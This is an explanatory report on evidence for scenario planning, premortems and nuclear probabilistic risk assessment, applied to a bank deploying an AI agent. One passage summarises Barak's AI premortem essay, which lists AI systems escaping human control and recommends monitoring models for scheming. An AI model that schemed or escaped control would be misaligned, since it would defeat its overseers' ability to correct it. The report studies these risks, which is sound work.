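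Chang and colleagues found no real difference between scenario training and probability training when they kept only people who had answered more than 30 questions. Average scores for these 384 people were 0.38 with either training and 0.42 without, an improvement of 10 or 11%. They argued that people who answered fewer questions probably did not take the task seriously. However, removing people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable, and Mellers and colleagues report that trained forecasters attempted fewer questions than untrained ones. There is good evidence that scenario training helped a little, but weaker evidence that probability training is better.

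*Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* reports that the Good Judgment Project went on to study over a million forecasts of more than 500 events. The additional data would not settle the question, because the project merged the two modules from the second year.

The test also involved much less than the bank's eight-stage procedure. Participants took a short course, wrote no long stories, and forecast events typically a few months away. A company that spends days on scenarios for 2029 might find them either more or less useful than these participants did.

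### When the stories add up to more than 100%

Philip Tetlock, one of the Good Judgment Project's leaders, had earlier found in a nearly 20-year study of experts' political predictions that scenarios could make good forecasters worse. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of Tetlock's 2005 book on the study, describes a test in which some of the experts estimated the chance that Canada would break up. Their probabilities for the simple question added up to 100%, as they should. Tetlock then split the question into many detailed scenarios, which combined separatist election wins, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of acrimony. The experts' probabilities for these added up to 158% on average.

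The experts who were normally best at forecasting had the most trouble with the exercise. Tetlock called them "foxes" because they draw on many ideas and change their minds readily, unlike "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. The foxes' probabilities added up to 209%. Even after they adjusted their figures to total 100%, their forecasts were less accurate than before the exercise and no better than the hedgehogs'. The exercise did not help the hedgehogs either, though it might have been expected to open their minds.

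An invented example for the bank shows why adjusting the total afterwards does not correct the error. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 10% chance that criminals will find a way to fool the bank's AI agent this year, and a 90% chance that they will not. The team then lists six ways they might do it. Each sounds possible, so the manager gives each one 5%. The criminals' chance of success is now 30%, which brings the total to 120% with the original 90% for failure. Scaling the total back to 100% leaves a 25% chance of success. If the team had listed twelve ways at 5% each, the same procedure would have given 40%, so the estimate depends heavily on how finely the team divided the question.

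The higher figure may be right. The manager may have said 10% because several of the six methods had not come to mind, in which case the list added useful information. But Tetlock's foxes became less accurate after going through the scenarios, so a rise in an estimate does not by itself show that the estimate has improved.

Vivid detail has a similar effect even in a single story. People can judge a detailed story to be more likely than one of its own parts, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. The bank's Jammed Phones story has four main steps, from the gang's trick to the jammed phone lines, and each step makes the next one easier to believe. But if each step had a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four happening would be only about 6%.

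The bank can reduce the problem by estimating the chance that fraud succeeds before anyone writes the stories, and asking for a specific reason if the estimate later goes up. The Good Judgment Project's scenario module warned people about probabilities that add up to more than 100%. That warning may partly explain why the training improved accuracy when Tetlock's exercise did not. The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the warning and how much from imagining new futures.

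Asking people for a probability on every outcome does not reliably make them less overconfident. In ten studies by Hu and Simmons (2019), participants predicted sports results or other people's preferences. Those who also had to estimate the probability of every possible outcome were usually more overconfident, apparently because doing so reinforced what they already believed. Hu and Simmons had expected the opposite. Their studies did not test scenario planning, but planners who put probabilities on all their futures are doing something similar.

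Reading one scenario can also distort people's forecasts under another. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* describes two experiments in which people forecast product demand or a stock index under a best-case or worst-case scenario. Their forecasts changed if they had also seen the opposite scenario, even though demand in a slump does not depend on whether the forecaster has read about a boom.

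### Whether scenarios reduce overconfidence

Consultants often recommend scenarios as a cure for overconfidence, and for a while the main evidence was an experiment on MBA students. In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Schoemaker (1993) asked students for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain some future figure, such as a profit margin or market share. The students gave wider ranges after working with scenarios. Schoemaker thought that scenarios offset overconfidence with another bias, the conjunction fallacy, by making unusual outcomes seem more likely than they are.

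The same effect seems to have misled Tetlock's foxes. Whether it helps presumably depends on how overconfident people were to start with. A manager who gives far too narrow ranges could benefit from an exaggerated sense of what might happen, while someone whose ranges are already about right could end up worse off.

In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) reported a result that looks like the opposite of Schoemaker's. They asked psychology undergraduates for long-range forecasts of such things as the murder rate in Chicago and the world's population. Students who read one or more scenarios became more confident in their forecasts than a control group. Schoemaker had no control group, so some of his students might have widened their ranges because they were answering a second time. His MBA students had also chosen their topics and knew more about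 them. The two results may also be compatible, because someone can accept a wider range of possible values while feeling surer of a best guess within it.

Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, report that they could not reproduce Schoemaker's result in a similar experiment, and that a separate team working with experienced professionals could not either. They describe experiments on scenario planning as extremely rare and conclude that scenario planning probably does not work through the conjunction fallacy. They also warn against expecting exact replication, because scenario exercises differ so much in method, participants and setting. That warning is reasonable, but a company deciding whether to pay for scenario planning still has no dependable evidence that it will make managers less overconfident.

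### Executives and real investments

In the United States in the 2010s, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues studied how scenario planning affected professionals' judgment of investments in roads, railways and ports (*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, 2014). They had found only three earlier experiments on scenario planning and managers' judgment, all with students. Their own participants included chief executives, transport managers from large firms and government planners. Each expert judged real proposed investments before a one-day workshop, after working through one assigned scenario, and again after seeing all the scenarios.

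At a US port, experts' average confidence was 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 after it, but they had changed their recommendation or their confidence in 198 of the 285 judgments (69%). Some experts became more confident and others less, so the average barely changed. At a state transport department, 55% of judgments changed, and overall confidence again did not clearly rise or fall.

The studies had no control group because the workshops fed into the agencies' actual planning. People often answer the same question slightly differently a few days later, and even a small shift on the seven-point confidence scale counts as a change, so some of the 69% would have changed without any scenarios.

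Phadnis and colleagues compared experts' judgments of investments before the workshop with their judgments after a single scenario. When experts changed their minds, 63% of the changes were in favour of investments the group had voted useful in that scenario, and 69% were against those it had voted wasteful. Experts who had been certain beforehand were much less likely to change their minds. The group discussion, rather than the scenario itself, could explain some of these changes. Either way, the results suggest that a company that shows its managers only one future may lead them to favour whatever suits that future.

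The third workshop, at a federal transport agency, tested whether people would choose more flexible plans. Before the workshop, 65% of recommendations were for the least flexible option, committing to specific projects. Afterwards that fell to 50%, and support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%. A similar shift at the bank would mean more managers choosing the staged launch over the full launch. This is probably the most encouraging result for people who use scenarios to make plans rather than forecasts. But participants could read in the questionnaire how flexible each option was. The investments also had a 30-year horizon, so nobody yet knows whether the flexible choices were better.

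Scenario planning is also supposed to make whole organisations more agile, meaning quicker to notice and respond to change. Chermack, Lindsey and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Perceptions of Organizational Agility*, ran scenario projects of about four months at four companies and surveyed 42 participants at the start and end. They found no significant change in how agile participants thought their companies were. The largest average difference was 0.11 points on a 0-to-6 scale. This is weak evidence against scenario planning, because the study was small, had no comparison group and did its final survey at the last workshop, before anyone had time to act on the scenarios. It also measured only opinions. A company could become faster at withdrawing a faulty product without its staff rating it as more agile, or they could rate it as more agile when it had not become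 faster.

Surveys of companies have a different weakness. Phadnis and colleagues mention one survey that linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but successful firms may be more likely to have the time and money to do it.

### Asking for "surprising" outcomes

Changing one word in the instructions may widen people's thinking more than much of the rest of the procedure does. At the fourth of the eight stages, planners choose two extreme but "plausible" outcomes for each cluster of forces. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, suspected that people take "plausible" to mean "probable" and so choose outcomes similar to what has happened before.

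They recruited 264 people online and showed them diagrams of the forces affecting Covid deaths in England and house prices in the UK. Everyone saw the current figure for each. The participants then gave a high and a low value for a date six months or a year ahead. Depending on their group, the instructions asked for values that were "probable", "plausible" or "surprising". The average gap between the high and low values was:

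| Values requested | House prices, simple diagram | House prices, complex diagram | Covid deaths, simple diagram | Covid deaths, complex diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | £66,413 | £85,378 | 5,123 | 5,172 |
| Plausible | £100,123 | £82,857 | 4,032 | 10,739 |
| Surprising | £174,251 | £212,619 | 39,935 | 10,120 |

(The paper also has columns labelled as distances from the current figure. For house prices these appear to be the estimates themselves, since subtracting the low column from the high one gives the range.)

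When the results for both diagrams were combined, only "surprising" produced a significantly wider range than the other two words on both topics. "Plausible" produced a wider range than "probable" only for house prices, and the difference was much smaller. More complicated diagrams made no significant difference.

The house-price result is fairly convincing, but the Covid result is less so. Much of the 39,935 comes from a few enormous guesses (the standard deviation was about 124,000). With the complex diagram, the "surprising" range was slightly narrower than the "plausible" one. The significance levels that Derbyshire and colleagues give for comparing pairs of words also match one-sided tests. On the more usual two-sided test, the Covid gap between "surprising" and "plausible" would narrowly miss the 5% significance threshold.

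The participants were educated members of the public rather than experts in pandemics or housing, and they worked alone for about 20 minutes. The experiment compared how wide their ranges were, and did not test whether people who thought more widely also judged the future better. A wider range is not necessarily a better forecast, since a prediction that house prices will be between £1 and £10 million would be right but useless.

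Still, the change takes almost no effort to try. The bank's team could ask each person to write down both a plausible and a surprising level of successful fraud, then discuss what would have to happen for fraud to reach the surprising level. The team should use the surprising figure to look for new causes, not as a forecast.

### Rare disasters remain untested

Of these studies, only the Good Judgment Project's experiment and Tetlock's exercise checked forecasts against what happened. The others measured confidence, the width of ranges, investment recommendations or opinions about a company. None measured whether scenarios help people foresee or prevent rare disasters.

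The Brier score would be a poor tool for that anyway. If an event's true probability is $p$ and a forecaster says $f$, the expected penalty for the error on a yes-or-no question is

$$2(f-p)^2$$

A forecaster who says 0% for a disaster with a 1-in-1,000 chance loses 0.000002 points on average. One who says 60% for an event with a 50% chance loses 0.02 points, ten thousand times as much. A forecaster could therefore dismiss every rare disaster as impossible and still win a tournament. Mellers and colleagues also tried a logarithmic score, which penalizes false certainty far more heavily, and their main results held. But the first year had only 85 scored questions. Even if all 85 had been about 1-in-1,000 disasters, there would probably have been no disasters to learn from.

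One question in the tournament did end in a surprise, though a less extreme one. Forecasters had to estimate the probability that a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill someone by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly the rate of such clashes in similar past periods, and lowered their estimates as months passed without a deadly clash. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question and untrained people working alone scored 1.31, equivalent to constant forecasts of about 15% and 19%. One event can't show that training hurts, and 15% may have been a sensible estimate, but this case illustrates how a method that improves accuracy on average can leave people slightly less prepared for a particular surprise.

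Forecasters were also too quick to rule things out. When they gave an outcome a 100% chance in the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time. Mellers and colleagues attributed this mainly to forecasters not updating their forecasts. In a company, the same early certainty can lead people to dismiss a scenario in a meeting and never revisit it.

In its last two years, the Good Judgment Project added a reminder about "wildcards, accidents, and black swans" to its training. Chang and colleagues later compared the accuracy of trained forecasters' forecasts by the reasons given for them. Forecasts that cited similar past events had much lower errors than average, while those that cited wildcards had about average errors. The forecasters chose when to cite each reason, so this was not an experiment, and questions with good historical comparisons may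 have been easier.

Some versions of scenario planning exclude rare disasters. *Scenario planning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that some guides tell planners to choose scenarios of roughly equal probability. Planners could use three scenarios with chances of 25%, 35% and 40%, but not 1%, 10% and 89%. A bank that followed this advice would drop the 1% scenario however much damage it would do.

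To test whether scenarios help, researchers could give teams a realistic system with hidden severe faults, have half the teams write scenarios, and count how many of the faults each team describes. This would be more practical than waiting for real disasters, which would take far too long.

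## The premortem and the experiments on it

A premortem is an exercise in which a team assumes its plan has already failed and writes down why. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how people make decisions at work, described it in a 2003 book and a 2007 *Harvard Business Review* article. It takes about an hour, far less than an eight-stage scenario project, and starts from a single bad future.

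### Klein's procedure

Collins, in *The premortem*, sets out the steps from the 2007 article, and the National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a short guide for American forecasters, gives timings from the book. The bank could apply them to its AI agent like this:

1. Everyone learns the plan, including what the agent may do, when it launches and how many call-centre jobs will go.
2. The leader announces that the plan has failed completely. In the 2003 version the leader looks into a crystal ball and sees a disaster so embarrassing that the team members no longer speak to each other. The ball does not show what caused it.
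3. Each person takes three minutes to write down every reason they can think of, especially any they would normally keep quiet about out of politeness.
4. The project manager reads out one reason, then the next person reads out one, and so on round the room until the lists are empty. Someone writes them all on a whiteboard.
5. The team changes the plan to deal with the two or three most worrying reasons and schedules another meeting for the rest.
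6. Every three or four months, the team takes the list out again and checks whether any of the problems are emerging.

The Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), whose members run sites for the US Department of Energy, allows up to 20 minutes of silent writing in its version of the premortem. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* also suggests inviting a "wild card", an experienced person with no direct connection to the project.

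### Two explanations

Klein thought that people who ask what could go wrong hold back without noticing, because they still assume the plan will work. Once the leader declares that the plan has failed, people only have to explain why, without arguing about whether it could fail.

The other explanation is social. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* points out that a team is usually most harmonious when a project starts, so anyone who raises a problem then can seem disloyal. In a premortem, everyone's task is to raise problems, and McKinsey's consultants have seen team members compete to name the most worrying one.

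One of Klein's own examples fits the social explanation better. A team was writing algorithms to help military planners run air campaigns. During the premortem, someone who had been silent until then said the algorithms would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would solve the problem but had been reluctant to mention it. People in the room already knew about both the problem and the solution, so they didn't need more imagination to find them.

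A premortem does not remove all social pressure, though. McDermott (2023), who took part in one of Klein's premortems as a new graduate, remembered feeling pressure to say something insightful. That pressure could lead people to favor clever reasons for the imagined failure over probable ones.

The two explanations lead to different advice. If premortems work mainly because people treat the failure as certain, an engineer can do a useful one alone. If they work mainly because they make it safe to raise doubts, they are most useful in teams where people are afraid to speak.

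### Where the 30% figure comes from

People who recommend premortems often say that the technique makes people 30% better at identifying the causes of future events. The figure goes back to an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). In his 2007 article, Klein wrote that they had found a 30% improvement in people's ability to "correctly identify" reasons for future outcomes.

As Collins explains, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell and colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons. Someone who would have listed ten reasons would now list thirteen, but the extra three might be far-fetched or repeat the first ten in different words.

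The stronger claim has spread anyway. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) repeats it for people who design AI systems, and EFCOG restated it as an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks. A longer list may well help a team that has time to sort it, but the 1989 experiment is not evidence that a premortem makes anyone more accurate.

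### Less confidence in the plan

Several later experiments measured people's confidence. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to evaluate a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. Each student did a premortem, listed pros and cons, listed only cons, critiqued the plan freely, or was in a control group. The premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

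*Premortem*, by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, found a similar drop in confidence with 53 students. The plan was a university's response to a possible security breach, in which everyone had five days to change their email password or lose access. Some students imagined that the plan had failed, some imagined that it had succeeded, and some did an unrelated task. The premortem lowered confidence more than the other two. In a second experiment with 43 students, group and individual premortems had about the same effect on confidence. This suggests that the certainty explanation is at least partly right, since someone working alone has no colleagues to fear. But 43 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and students have little reason to fear speaking up about an imaginary password policy.

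As with scenarios, lower confidence is only an improvement if people were too confident before. Suppose the bank's plan has an 80% chance of success, and a premortem lowers a manager's estimate from 90% to 60%. The new estimate is further from the true chance, and the expected penalty on the Brier score rises from $2(0.9-0.8)^2 = 0.02$ to $2(0.6-0.8)^2 = 0.08$. Neither of these experiments compared confidence with how a plan turned out. Klein was also an author of the first experiment, and Veinott of both, so tests by people less attached to the method would be useful.

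In 2004, Sanna and Schwarz reported that students became less overconfident about an exam after an exercise similar to a premortem, in which they listed reasons they might do poorly. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, could not reproduce the result. Their students considered why they *might* fail, without assuming that they had, so the failed replication is only indirect evidence against premortems.

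### More risks, and some of the right ones

The most useful experiment for a company is by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), because it came closest to checking people's fears against real events. They recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers and randomly assigned them to teams of four to six. Each team learned either the premortem or ordinary brainstorming. The teams then had 45 minutes to find the risks in the same project and recommend changes to the plan. The project was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact.

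A panel of senior faculty members scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. A "quality" risk was one that scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. According to Collins, the premortem teams found significantly more quality risks and proposed more effective changes. The scenario came from a real project that had run into serious problems its planners had missed, and the premortem teams were also better at naming those problems.

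That last result is the best evidence that a premortem can uncover severe risks that a normal planning meeting would miss, but it has limits. With four to six people in each team, there were at most 25 teams, and they all studied the same torpedo. A team that names more strange disasters is also more likely to match a real one by luck, so it would help to know how many false alarms came with each correct guess. Gallop reports in *How to Catch a Black Swan*, the dissertation based on this work, that the premortem beat brainstorming in three of the hypothesis tests.

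It is also unclear which part of the procedure helped. Klein's version has people write alone before they talk, and Keysor and colleagues cite research showing that people brainstorming in groups come up with fewer unique ideas than people working individually. Starting a brainstorming session with three minutes of silent writing might close some of the gap.

*Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018) describes an experiment in which 111 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms looked for possible fraud. By Dickinson's account, premortems produced more fraud risks than brainstorming did, and better ones.

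The premortem's advantage is less clear against a stronger alternative, imagining a worst-case scenario. In one laboratory study, 72 members of university organisations used one of the two methods to evaluate their own group's plan for an engineering task. Both methods produced about the same number of reasons for failure and solutions, but of different types. In another study, 82 people evaluated a complex plan that was new to them, and the premortem produced more reasons. A team that already imagines worst cases may not find many more reasons or solutions by switching to the premortem, but it could get a more varied list by using both.

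The largest field record comes from the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, where teams identified 1,232 risks in 39 premortems, an average of 32 per premortem in about three hours. Of the 425 risks that projects carried through to their formal registers, 313 (74%) came from premortems. EFCOG concluded that the method was far more efficient than others, but the premortems came first, and any reasonable method might have found most of the 313 if it had had the first chance at the obvious risks. EFCOG did not report how many of the risks later happened. It advised projects to follow every premortem with a separate review of each stage of the work, because those reviews had found the other 26%.

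### Whether people act on the list

The researcher behind the two laboratory studies also tested 52 army cadets, this time measuring what they did. Teams of cadets did six timed field exercises, using a premortem for half of the exercises and a standard military method of checking plans for the rest. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls and were less likely to fixate on one approach, and they took no longer overall. *Premortem light*, which describes a field test of the same design, reports that the plans were also better. The exercises involved small errors that cadets could make several times in a day, so the results provide little evidence about disasters that happen once in a thousand projects.

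*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) reports a much larger set of studies, with less encouraging results. In these studies, 937 people predicted basketball playoffs, 708 made fantasy football predictions, 615 set themselves health goals, and 85 solved anagrams in a pilot. Some did a premortem, imagining that they had done badly and explaining why. Others imagined doing well, imagined a result without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no exercise. As in the earlier experiments, the premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who did one were more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. They also did no more than the other groups to improve their results when they had the chance, for example by doing more research.

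These were individuals with personal goals, and some of the outside causes were real, since luck does decide some basketball games. Still, a team at the bank could easily write "criminals got cleverer" or "the supplier changed the model" and feel it had done its job. Klein's fifth step is meant to prevent this. The bank could make that step harder to skip by requiring each serious reason to end in something the bank itself will do. For a change of model, it might rerun all its fraud tests before the new version reaches customers.

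Dickinson suggests repeating the exercise halfway through a project, the point at which earlier research found teams most willing to change how they worked. The evidence for this "midmortem" is feedback from 14 executive MBA students, but there is also a practical argument for using it on an AI product, since the model, its users and the people attacking it may all have changed since launch.

Some organisations have reasons to keep the list secret. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who used premortems in government, warned that the results could leak to the press or Congress and undermine support for a strategy. They also worried that participants would use the exercise to weaken or delay a plan, so they held premortems quietly, in a trusted group, with no written record. A company's lawyers might well prefer the same. But without a record, nobody can establish after a disaster whether the team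 failed to describe it or described it and dismissed it, and step six becomes impossible because there is no list to return to.

### Premortems about AI

In July 2026 Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, published *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay that assumes the transition to human-level AI has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity. He sorts the possible causes into misuse of AI by attackers, AI systems that escape human control, a few people seizing power, a shift in world power towards authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess" in which many smaller problems combine. He guesses that the last is the most likely cause. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, and a terrorist attack leads the US government to bar new models from general release, so only the AI labs' researchers and national security users have them.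 China starts a secret programme of its own, and one side eventually strikes first.

Comparing these failures shows that a remedy for one can worsen another. Restricting powerful models to a few trusted users could prevent some attacks, but it would also give those users more power over everyone else. Barak therefore looks for steps that would help in most of the failures, much as scenario planners look for moves that make sense in every future. He wants better methods for controlling AI systems, stronger defences against cyberattacks and engineered viruses, updated surveillance laws, and capable AI tools for the bodies that oversee government. Most of these are steps for governments to take, but an AI company could act immediately on his advice to monitor models throughout training for scheming (secretly pursuing their own goals), before they become good at hiding it.

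Barak's essay departs from Klein's rules where he argues that some of the failures are unlikely. He says, for example, that AI will probably help cyber defenders more than attackers. He may be right, but in a premortem, participants assume the attackers have already won and explain how. He gives a decent explanation in the same essay, which is that attackers may adopt new tools sooner, while hospitals and city halls cannot afford full-time security staff. A software supplier could act on that by offering to install patches for its smaller customers.

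In *Harvard Business Review* in May 2026, Reid Blackman, who advises companies on AI ethics, proposed a smaller-scale exercise in which companies name their AI "nightmares". *Why Traditional AI Risk Frameworks Are Breaking Down*, a People Managing People interview with Blackman, lists his three questions: what are the organisation's ethical nightmares with AI, what resources does it have to avoid them, and how will it train people to use those resources? A whole company, one department or the team buying a single product can answer them. For a purchase, Blackman would put human resources, data science and legal or compliance staff on the team, ideally with someone from the vendor. His course, The Ethical Nightmare Challenge, takes such teams through seven steps to identify, score and avoid nightmares.

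Blackman used to start with values such as fairness, but found that executives could not say what those values meant in practice. They agreed much more easily on what would be terrible. His account is plausible, though he sells the training and his evidence is how clients have reacted. His first question also asks people for outcomes, which leaves the causes open. One of his examples is a company discovering that its hiring software has systematically kept women over forty from getting interviews. A team could take that as the failure in a premortem and ask how it happened. The software might have copied past hiring decisions, penalised career breaks, or changed when the vendor updated it. All three causes suggest comparing interview rates by age and sex before launch and after every update.

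Researchers have also written premortems for AI models to do. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a language model to imagine that the consensus forecast turned out badly wrong, then explain first how it could have been too high and then how it could have been too low. Human teams could borrow the second step. The bank would also have to explain how its staged launch failed because it was too cautious, perhaps because customers left for a rival whose agent could make payments from the first day.

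## Reactor accident probabilities and their use for AI

A team can use a premortem to list thirty reasons why its plan might fail and still not know which are likely. In the 1950s nuclear engineers had the same difficulty judging the likelihood of an accident that no commercial plant had yet suffered. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a reactor could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage if it lost its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed. The US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year. But according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude".

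In 1972 the commission funded a three-year, $3 million study to estimate the probability of reactor accidents, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine of the commission's staff. By the time they finished in 1975, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over as regulator. Their report, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study*, is also known as WASH-1400. It was the first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment, a method that estimates the chance of an accident by combining the chances of the events that lead to it. According to the NRC's own history, some officials hoped the study would prove that reactors were safe.

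### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and works forwards. Suppose a pipe springs a small leak. Does the reactor shut down? Do the pumps replace the lost water? Does the containment building hold? Each question splits the path in two, and the chance of reaching the end of a path is the product of the chances along it.

A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards to its causes. Take "the pumps deliver no water". If there are two pumps and either is enough, both have to fail, so the engineer joins them with an AND gate. A single blocked pipe that feeds both pumps would also stop the water, so it joins the tree through an OR gate. For independent events $A$ and $B$, the rules are

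$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B), \qquad P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A)\,P(B)$$

If each pump fails once in 1,000 demands, the AND rule gives one double failure in a million. This is only correct if the failures are independent, and pumps in the same building often are not. They may share a power supply, a manufacturer's defect or a technician who makes the same mistake on both. Let $p$ be the chance that one pump fails and $\beta$ the share of failures whose cause affects both. Then

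$$P(\text{both fail}) = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the probability that both fail is about 0.0001, or one in 10,000. So when a tenth of failures have a shared cause, the pair is about a hundred times more likely to fail than the simple calculation gives.

Adding a third identical pump would barely help. If pumps failed independently, it would cut the chance of total failure from one in a million to one in a billion. But if the shared causes disable all three, the chance stays at about one in 10,000. A different kind of pump with its own power supply would be a better use of the money.

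People can be a shared cause too. Suppose that operators misread a gauge and switch off working pumps in 1 leak out of 100, and that leaks happen once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Leaving out the blocked pipe, these invented figures give:

| Failures included | Chance of no water after a leak | Core damage per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pump failures | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
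| Shared causes as well | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10 million |
| Operators' mistakes as well | about 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100,000 |

The estimate rises ten-thousandfold without any change to the plant. A very low accident probability may therefore mean that a system is very safe or that the analyst left something out.

### The 1975 estimate and its critics

Rasmussen's team devoted an appendix to shared causes of failure. They estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. The NRC's summary for the public includes a question about the chance of a meltdown in the year 2000 if 1,000 reactors were running. At one in 20,000 per reactor, the chance that year would be about 5%.

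Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC appointed an outside group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) approved of the method but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. According to an NRC summary, they were sure that the error bounds were in general "greatly understated". They also found that the study's staff had ignored or evaded some valid criticisms, and that the study's report was so unclear that reviewers struggled to follow its reasoning.

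The group's distinction is useful to anyone who reads a risk estimate. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right even if no one could measure whether they were. The size of the possible error affects which decisions an estimate supports. If an estimate of one in 20,000 might be wrong by a factor of five, the true rate is no worse than one in 4,000. If it might be wrong by a factor of fifty, the true rate could be one in 400, and a country with 100 reactors could expect a meltdown every four years.

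In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the study's executive summary. It no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable, according to a statement quoted by WISE International, an anti-nuclear group.

### Three Mile Island

The study's ranking of accidents turned out to be more useful than its estimate of the total risk. Regulators had concentrated on a sudden break in one of the largest pipes, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk. Lewis and colleagues complained in 1978 that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding.

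On 28 March 1979, the pumps that normally fed water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped. Three emergency pumps started, but no water got through because someone had left valves closed on both of the lines they fed. This was a shared-cause failure, in which one mistake blocked the water from all three pumps. Operators opened the valves after eight minutes, and the mistake probably made little difference to the outcome.

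The more serious failure was a relief valve that opened to reduce pressure and then stuck open, which had the same effect as a small leak. A light on the control panel showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Another instrument seemed to show too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment building held and little radiation escaped.

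Much the same thing had happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977. A relief valve stuck open and operators cut the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, wrote a memo warning that the same mistake at higher power could uncover the core. More than a year later, the operators at Three Mile Island still had no new instructions.

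The accident belonged to a category that analysts had ranked highly, and it closely resembled an earlier incident that had already frightened one engineer. Better estimates would not have helped unless they changed the operators' training. The study had also counted human error mostly as steps people forget or equipment they leave in the wrong position. It is much harder to list the harmful things trained people might do on purpose because a misleading instrument leads them to think they are right.

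### Fukushima's two tsunami estimates

When the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built the Fukushima Daiichi plant, it designed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres. It later raised the figure to 5.7 metres and, in 2009, to 6.1 metres. Government seismologists had said in 2002 that a major tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. In 2008, a year before TEPCO adopted the 6.1-metre figure, engineers working for the company modelled such an earthquake off Fukushima and found that the water would reach 15.7 metres. The ground around the first four reactors was 10 metres above the sea.

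That July, TEPCO's managers decided to put off building defences against a tsunami of this size and to ask Japan's civil engineering society to study the question. TEPCO reported the 15.7-metre figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011. Four days later, an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and a tsunami flooded the site to about 14 or 15 metres above sea level. The water disabled emergency generators, electrical switchgear and seawater pumps at the same time, and three reactor cores melted.

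TEPCO had described the danger and then put off deciding what to do about it. Its managers could argue for waiting because the estimate assumed an earthquake that nobody had recorded off Fukushima, and Japanese courts eventually acquitted the executives charged with negligence. But while they waited for the study, they could have installed watertight doors or put spare generators on higher ground, which would have taken less time than building a sea wall and might have saved the plant.

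The operator of Tokai No. 2, a plant farther down the coast, did act on a higher estimate. It raised the wall around the plant's seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres after the local government revised its tsunami forecast. The tsunami there reached about 5.4 metres. It flooded one pump through a gap workers had not yet sealed, but two of the three emergency generators kept running, and the reactor cooled safely.

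If a flood like this is likely enough, refining the pumps' failure rates barely changes the estimated chance of core damage. For example, if a tsunami high enough to disable all the cooling arrives once in 1,000 years, the chance of core damage is at least about one in 1,000 a year, however reliable the pumps are.

### Predicted and observed meltdowns

The world's commercial power reactors had run for about 20,000 reactor-years by 2025. At the 1975 rate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, one would be expected in that time. There have been three well-known ones, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima. If the 1975 rate were correct, the chance of three or more would be about 8%, so three accidents make the estimate look somewhat low but do not refute it.

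The conclusion changes with the method of counting:

- Five reactors melted, because Fukushima lost three. If these were five independent events, the chance of seeing so many would be only 0.4%. But they were not independent, since one tsunami caused three of them.
- The study analysed two American plants. The United States has had one meltdown accident at a large commercial plant in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, and at the predicted rate the chance of at least one was about 22%.
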